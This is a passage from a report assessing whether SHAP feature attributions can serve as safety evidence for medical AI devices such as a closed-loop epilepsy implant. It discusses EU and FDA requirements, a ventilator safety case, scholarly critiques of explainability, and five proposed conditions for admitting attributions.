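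Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its professional users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires human oversight. The people responsible for it must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The article mentions interpretation tools as an aid to understanding the output but doesn't specify a method. SHAP could be one such tool, and so could a display of the raw signal beside the detector's threshold.

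The Act requires human oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and setting. People can't approve each pulse from an implant, so a reasonable arrangement might combine regular reviews of stored alarms, limits that the clinician sets, and a way for the patient to stop stimulation. A SHAP chart could help with the reviews.

The Act deals with proof in other articles. Article 9 requires a risk-management process, including tests against measures the manufacturer defined beforehand. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. An implant that retrains itself on recordings of seizures it has interrupted could create such a loop.

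Another article gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, but it covers a separate list of uses, such as decisions about credit or jobs. A patient could not normally use it to demand an explanation of why an implant fired.

As adopted in 2024, the Act would have applied its high-risk requirements to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed that most of the high-risk requirements should no longer apply to medical devices directly and could apply only through device law. Such proposals need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, so manufacturers need to check the amended text before planning around these dates. The duty to provide clinical evidence does not depend on these dates, because it comes from the Medical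 Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021.

### What outsiders can learn about an authorised device

A hospital's safety board seldom sees the full file that a manufacturer sends to a regulator, but it can read the public summary that the FDA publishes for most devices it authorises. In its 2025 draft, the FDA recommends that the summary of an AI device state that the device uses AI, explain what the AI does, name the type of model and its limitations, and describe how the manufacturer will update the model. The summary should also give the size and source of the development and validation data, compare the patients in the data with those who will use the device, explain how the manufacturer kept the test data separate from the training data, and report the statistical uncertainty of the predictions.

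The FDA suggests, but does not require, a model card, which is a short standard form for facts about the device. It says research has shown that model cards can increase users' trust and understanding. The recommended contents do not include a ranking of features.

A regulator can disclose a lot about a device's safety without feature attributions. The summaries for the two marketed brain implants, for example, describe bench tests, trial results and known hazards. The RNS System's summary dates from 2013, four years before Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP.

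Public information about other AI devices can be much less detailed. In the study of 950 authorised devices by Lee, Kramer and colleagues, some had no reported clinical validation. If a device's summary doesn't describe the test patients, a safety board can't tell whether the reported accuracy applies to its own patients, and it should ask the manufacturer for that information before anyone implants the device. If the summary lacks a SHAP chart, the board loses only a possible source of leads for further tests.

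## Should SHAP results be admitted into a safety case?

A safety case can include SHAP results as evidence about what a model relies on, but not as evidence that the device is safe. Researchers who defend explanations and those who criticise them mostly accept this, although their papers can read as if they disagreed completely. Much of the criticism targets rules that would require an explanation from every device, while the defenders argue that explanations are worth having.

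### A safety argument for a ventilator model

Jia and colleagues show in detail where an attribution can fit in a safety case. Their model uses 25 features to predict whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. The safety requirement is that the prediction be timely, because doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long keeps the patient at risk of complications such as pneumonia.

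Their safety argument is a tree. The top claim is that the model meets this requirement, and the narrower claims below it each need their own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | How complete is it? |
|---|---|---|
| The data are accurate, complete, balanced and relevant | None in this argument | Left for later |
| The choice of algorithm weighs performance against explainability | A comparison of six kinds of model | Complete |
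| The training reflects the safety requirement | A search for training cases that distort predictions | Partial |
| The software gives correct and repeatable results | None in this argument | Left for later |
| The model performs well | An AUC of 0.923 | Complete |
| The model is robust | Changes that reverse the prediction for one patient | Partial |
| The model has learned a valid clinical association | DeepLIFT scores, medical literature and clinicians' opinions | Complete |

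Only the last claim rests on a feature attribution. Jia and colleagues averaged the DeepLIFT scores over the whole dataset. The five highest-ranked features were the patient's level of sedation, the share of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. The researchers compared this ranking with a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators, consulted clinicians, and concluded that the ranking made medical sense.

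The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, even for this narrow claim. Doctors often reduce sedation and change the ventilator's mode as they prepare to remove the tube. Another input records whether the patient has passed a trial of breathing unaided, which doctors use to decide whether the patient is ready. If the model learned from the times when doctors removed the tube, it may partly recognise that they had already decided to remove it, much as Epic's sepsis model seems to have learned from clinicians' suspicions. The ranking would match the checklist whether or not it did this. A better test would use only data from before the doctors began these preparations.

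The choice of baseline is another weakness. Jia and colleagues state that their baseline is the lowest value of each feature in the dataset, but a patient with the lowest heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level all at once almost certainly never existed. A single data-entry error can also change this baseline. Suppose the lowest true heart rate is 40, but someone has mistyped one entry as 0. In a weighted-sum model, the attribution score for a heart rate of 80 would double, because its distance from the baseline would grow from 40 to 80.

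The evidence for robustness comes from counterfactual examples, which are altered inputs that reverse a prediction. For one 78-year-old patient, the software found three, and the smallest changes involved five features. Jia and colleagues take this as a sign that the prediction for that patient is robust, but three examples do not prove that no smaller change would reverse it. They acknowledge that one patient is not enough.

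The researchers also looked for training cases that made a prediction worse. For one patient whom the model had wrongly judged ready to have the breathing tube removed, the 15 most harmful training cases included three patients whose tubes had to be put back within 48 hours. The researchers therefore left all such patients out of the training data. This may have removed misleading examples, but doctors may have misjudged the timing for these patients too, so the safety case should include tests on them.

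Jia and colleagues do not think that this evidence justifies using the model on patients, and they write that clinical trials will often be necessary. Strengthening one claim in a safety case can add little when another is weak. As a rough calculation, suppose a safety board is 95% confident in six of the seven claims and 50% confident in the seventh, that the software works correctly. If the claims are independent and all must be true, the board's confidence in the whole argument should be about 37% ($0.95^6 \times 0.5$). A perfect attribution that made the clinical association certain would raise this to only 39%, while ordinary software testing that raised confidence in the seventh claim to 95% would raise it to 70%.

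### A proposal for the NHS

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes giving attributions a larger role in the UK's National Health Service (NHS). Robert Gigiu is a nurse and independent researcher, so his proposal is not NHS policy. Two NHS standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy health software, already require a hazard log, a safety case and monitoring after release. Gigiu notes that they do not define how explanations of an AI model should serve as evidence.

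The framework would add explanations at five stages: finding hazards, checking individual predictions, testing whether clinicians can use the explanations, justifying the remaining risk, and monitoring the model after release. SHAP charts could go into the hazard log at the first stage and into the safety case later.

Gigiu illustrates this with a simulated warning system for sepsis. A SHAP chart shows that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and very little on lactate and breathing rate. The safety team records the hazard that the model may miss patients whose sepsis looks unusual. After the developers add data and retrain the model, the SHAP scores are better balanced and LIME explanations match the expected physiology. These results then go into the safety case as validation evidence.

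The first half of this example is a good use of SHAP, because the chart points to a specific hazard that someone can investigate. The second half is much less convincing, because the hazard was that the model would miss patients, and the example gives no count of missed patients before or after retraining. A developer could keep retraining until the chart looked right and still miss just as many patients.

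The paper reports no test beyond this simulation, and the framework had not been tried in a working NHS service when the paper appeared in November 2025. Gigiu suggests pilot studies in the MHRA's AI Airlock and recommends starting with lower-risk software, such as tools that help with clinical documentation, which would make a closed-loop brain implant one of the last devices to try it on.

Gigiu calls the evidence from explanations "corroborative rather than conclusive", but elsewhere describes it as core safety evidence. The first description is more accurate. Gigiu also sensibly recommends storing every chart with the exact version of the model and data behind it, and reporting how stable the explanation is.

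### Do explanations create false understanding?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explainability methods are unlikely to deliver the trust, transparency and protection from bias that people expect of them in decisions about individual patients. They prefer "thorough and rigorous validation" in many different populations (quoted in Holm, 2023, *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*).

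One of their reasons is the "interpretability gap". A heatmap may highlight part of a lung without showing what the model found there, so the doctor usually assumes it was what they would have looked for. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply that this problem mostly affects images. A single pixel means nothing by itself, but a high attribution score for blood glucose refers to something a doctor understands.

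Brain signals fall somewhere in between. A SHAP bar labelled "gamma power" identifies a measurement but not its source, which could be the brain or the jaw muscles. The interpretation most favourable to the model is that the signal comes from a seizure.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, argue that explanation methods give users "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the device. In their account, an explanation method fits a simple model to the outputs of a complex one and offers the simple model's reasons, which may not be the complex model's. The explanation may also change sharply after a tiny change in the input. If a device has several opaque components, an accident investigator would have to piece together several partial explanations.

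This account fits LIME better than SHAP. TreeSHAP, for example, calculates exact scores from the model's own trees and does not fit a second model. But exact scores can still give a false sense of understanding. The two detectors in the first section have identical SHAP charts, so a board that saw the charts might think it understood both detectors, although only one would raise an alarm on line length alone.

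Babic and colleagues object to regulators making explanations a condition of sale, but they accept that researchers may use explanations to find hypotheses to test or to improve a system. For higher-risk devices, they want more emphasis on well-designed clinical trials that show how the device performs when its intended users operate it.

### Should developers use readable models instead?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) recommends replacing opaque models with ones that people can understand. Rudin argues that explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original.

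This argument proves less than it seems to, because SHAP scores can be accurate summaries of a model without being a replacement for it. Similarly, the average temperature for July can be accurate even though nobody can work out the weather on 12 July from it. Rudin partly anticipates this reply by suggesting that many explanations be called "summaries of predictions". Her argument does show that an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, and in a safety case what it omits may be the hazard.

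Her case for readable models is stronger. She reports that when the data consist of meaningful features, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The bigger gains came from interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and trying again, which is easier with a readable model.

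Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would bar anyone from deploying an opaque model if a readable model performed equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes an even stricter version that would require organisations to prove that no readable model has similar accuracy. That would be nearly impossible, because someone could always try another readable model. The reporting rule is much more practical, and a safety board could adopt it without waiting for a regulator.

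The ventilator study shows what such a report might look like. Logistic regression, a readable model that adds up weighted inputs, had an AUC of 0.827, and the neural network had 0.923. Out of 1,000 pairs of patients in which only one patient is ready, logistic regression would put about 173 in the wrong order and the network about 77. That difference seems a good reason to prefer the network.

However, in the same comparison, a random forest had an AUC of 0.748 and a single decision tree had 0.808. A forest usually does at least as well as one tree, so better tuning might have improved some of the alternatives. Rudin would also expect a developer to work on the features before giving up on a readable model. Jia and colleagues agree that the developer should choose a readable model if it performs similarly.

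Rudin expects readable models to do well on data like the epilepsy implant's 32 features. The implant's developer should therefore report how many seizures a weighted sum or a short list of rules would catch at the same false-alarm rate. If the learned model does no better, the board has no reason to accept the extra difficulty of explaining it. If it catches many more seizures, refusing it would also harm patients. Babic and colleagues similarly would accept an opaque model for detecting irregular heartbeats if it were more accurate, but would want a readable one for deciding who gets a scarce dialysis machine, because patients are entitled to know how such decisions are made.

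A readable model would still need the same tests of the whole device.

### The defence of imperfect explanations

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that these explanations can be useful even though they do not reproduce a model's reasoning. It points out that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and that doctors rely on explanations from colleagues that may not describe how those colleagues reached their conclusions.

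In a study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with a model and saliency maps than with the model alone. With the maps, they followed correct predictions more often and overruled more of the wrong ones. This is better evidence for explanations than most of the trials described earlier, and it shows that explanations can work as a safeguard in some settings. In another study, by Wang and Yin, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if its inputs changed. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem rules out a general guarantee that SHAP will help people do this, but it doesn't rule out an average improvement for a particular model and group of users.

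The comparison with human explanations is less helpful for a safety case. A hospital may find a surgeon's account of an operation useful, but it also looks at how the surgeon's patients fared. The gain in accuracy came from people who had time to reject a suggestion, and nobody has that time when an implant stimulates by itself. Hatherley and colleagues themselves say that explanations are no "silver bullet" and call for detailed monitoring of medical AI after release.

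### Can reliability replace explanation?

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that doctors can be justified in trusting an opaque model if it is reliable, a view they call computational reliabilism. For example, a doctor may believe a program's recommended chemotherapy dose if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow the calculation. Evidence of reliability can come from verification and validation, robustness tests, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

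Durán and Jongsma also object that an explanation method is itself an algorithm. If a doctor cannot trust a model without inspecting it, an explanation from a second algorithm only moves the problem to that algorithm. This is a good reason to test SHAP software, but not to reject it. Engineers can run it on small models whose Shapley values they can work out by hand, or on models in which they have planted a known fault. They can thus establish SHAP's reliability in the way that Durán and Jongsma recommend for the model. The two authors also say that transparency could serve as one more sign of reliability, so their view leaves room for attributions in a safety case.

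A doctor can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a model that predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Two doctors accept the prediction and want to put safety first, but one gives antibiotics at once and the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) also discuss this difference between belief and action in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

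With an implant, people have to make this kind of choice in advance. A lower alarm threshold treats more seizures but causes more unnecessary pulses. The right balance depends on how much harm each error does and what the patient prefers, so neither a SHAP chart nor an accuracy figure can determine it. The safety case should therefore record who chose the threshold and why.

### Why validation still leaves a need for oversight

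Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations cannot replace rigorous evaluation, but they argue that developers don't have to choose between the two. Clinical trials can enrol unrepresentative patients or go out of date, and a model can become less reliable when its input data change. They also worry about a loss of human control that clinical validation alone cannot prevent. They add that trials are slow and expensive, so it helps if an explanation can expose an implausible model before a trial begins.

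The last argument is persuasive if an implausible chart leads to further tests. Discarding the model on the chart alone would be a mistake, because the suspicious feature may be a suppressor variable that makes the model more accurate. The argument about control is also sound, but it supports oversight in general, and most of the safeguards described earlier work without SHAP.

Holm defends explanations for a different reason, which is that doctors and patients are supposed to make decisions together. If an opaque model recommends that a patient with breast cancer have both breasts removed, Holm argues, doctor and patient cannot properly decide together when all they know is that the model is usually right. Someone considering an epilepsy implant also faces a serious shared decision, but mainly needs to know how many seizures the device prevents, the risks of surgery and how the alternatives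 compare. SHAP scores for an alarm do not provide this information.

Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem to the extent that it undermines two purposes: making sure that a model works beyond its original data, and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together. When an implant acts alone, no clinician shares the decision, so the first purpose matters most. Developers can check this directly by testing the detector on new patients.

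### Where the two sides agree

Much of the disagreement disappears once the claim is specific.

| Claim that an attribution might support | Defenders of explanations | Critics of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| "This feature may be causing a problem and needs a test" | Yes | Babic and colleagues accept this use in research and development |
| "The model relies on medically sensible features" | Yes, according to Jia and colleagues, if experts and the literature agree | Doubtful, and Rudin would rather read the model itself |
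| "This particular prediction is correct" | Explanations can sometimes help clinicians judge this | No |
| "The device is safe" | Not without other evidence | No |

The two sides agree about the first and last rows. The third row matters for advisory software but hardly matters for an implant that acts by itself. That leaves the second row, the claim that the epilepsy implant's developer made with the bar chart. The critics are right that a plausible ranking is weak support for this claim, but a developer can strengthen the evidence by testing the ranking.

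### Five conditions for admitting an attribution

The conditions below are this report's own, based on the evidence of SHAP's weaknesses. They do not come from a standard, a regulator or any one of the papers discussed here. The right-hand column applies them to the epilepsy implant, using invented figures.

| Condition | Example for the epilepsy implant |
|---|---|
| A named hazard | Unnecessary stimulation while the patient chews |
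| A prediction fixed in advance | Gamma power will have the highest score in at least 80% of false alarms during meals |
| A stated baseline and version of SHAP | Interventional SHAP, with seizure-free recordings of the same patients at rest |
| Stability across retrained models | The prediction holds in at least 23 of 25 retrained detectors, as well as in the one inside the implant |
| Confirmation by changing the input | The false alarms stop when engineers replace the features that chewing affects with resting values |

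Unless the developer names a hazard, the board cannot tell which risk the chart is supposed to address. A hazard log would list unnecessary stimulation during meals, but not the claim that "the detector uses sensible features". The developer can estimate how often this stimulation happens and how much harm it causes, and can look for a way to prevent it.

Fixing a prediction before seeing the chart guards against finding a reason for whatever it shows. Suppose medical papers link 20 of the implant's 32 features to seizures. If the chart ranked the features at random, the top two would both come from those 20 about 38% of the time ($20/32 \times 19/31$), and a neurologist might approve. A single feature named beforehand would come first only about 3% of the time. The developer should also write down what result would count against the claim. If the developer predicts that a feature will not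 matter, the board needs to know how often the method detects dependence on such a feature when engineers have deliberately introduced it.

The safety case has to state the baseline and the version of SHAP, because changing either can change the scores. Resting recordings are a suitable baseline for a question about meals, since the comparison is between chewing and not chewing. If the baseline included many seizures, gamma power might get a low score during meals because it is even higher during seizures.

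A result that disappears when the developer retrains the detector may still be true of the detector in the implant, but the developer cannot present it as a property of the design or assume that it will hold for the next version. The board should therefore see the deployed detector's scores beside those of the retrained detectors.

Changing the input is the most important condition, because it tests the model's behaviour directly. The test should include a comparison, such as the random X-ray patches that DeGrave and colleagues swapped. Suppose replacing the chewing-related features removes 180 of 200 false alarms. If replacing the same number of other features removes only 14, the chewing-related features clearly matter. If it removes 170, the detector may just stop raising alarms after any change to its inputs.

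This last test makes SHAP unnecessary when engineers already suspect chewing, since they can record some meals and count the alarms. SHAP is more useful when nobody knows the cause. With 32 features, any of 496 pairs or 4,960 groups of three could be responsible, and the scores can help engineers choose which to change first. In the safety case, the attribution then mainly explains why the developer chose those tests.

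### The strongest claim for the epilepsy implant

The bar chart that the developer showed the safety board meets none of the five conditions. It names no hazard, and the developer chose the interpretation after seeing the result. The board has no baseline, no scores from retrained detectors and no test with changed inputs. If the calculation is correct, the strongest claim the chart can support is this:

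> On average over the recordings analysed, and relative to the baseline used, this detector's alarm scores depended mainly on line length and gamma power.

The SHAP result gives the board a reason to worry as well as some reassurance. If the detector relies heavily on gamma power, anything else that raises gamma power might trigger the implant. The tall bar for gamma power, which the developer presented as a sign of safety, therefore belongs in the hazard log, along with the question of whether chewing could trigger the implant.

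Suppose the developer then carries out the work in the table, and gamma power has the highest score in 170 of the 200 false alarms. If the result also holds in the retrained detectors, the safety case could include a stronger claim:

> In this version of the detector, gamma power had the highest interventional SHAP score in 170 of 200 false alarms during meals, with resting recordings of the same patients as the baseline. Replacing the features that chewing affects with resting values stopped 180 of the 200 alarms. Chewing is therefore a likely cause of unnecessary stimulation in these patients, and the device needs a control for it.

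This claim identifies a problem. To show that it is under control, the developer has to add a safeguard, such as a reference electrode near the jaw, and record new meals to check whether false alarms have become rare. The developer also has to check that the implant still detects seizures that begin while the patient is eating. Both checks rely on counts of alarms and seizures rather than on SHAP scores.

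If the reference electrode becomes a new input, the developer will have to retrain the detector, and the claim about the old version will no longer apply. Jia and colleagues advise regenerating explanations whenever a model changes. The safety case should therefore give the detector's version number beside each SHAP result, so that nobody uses an old chart to support a new detector.
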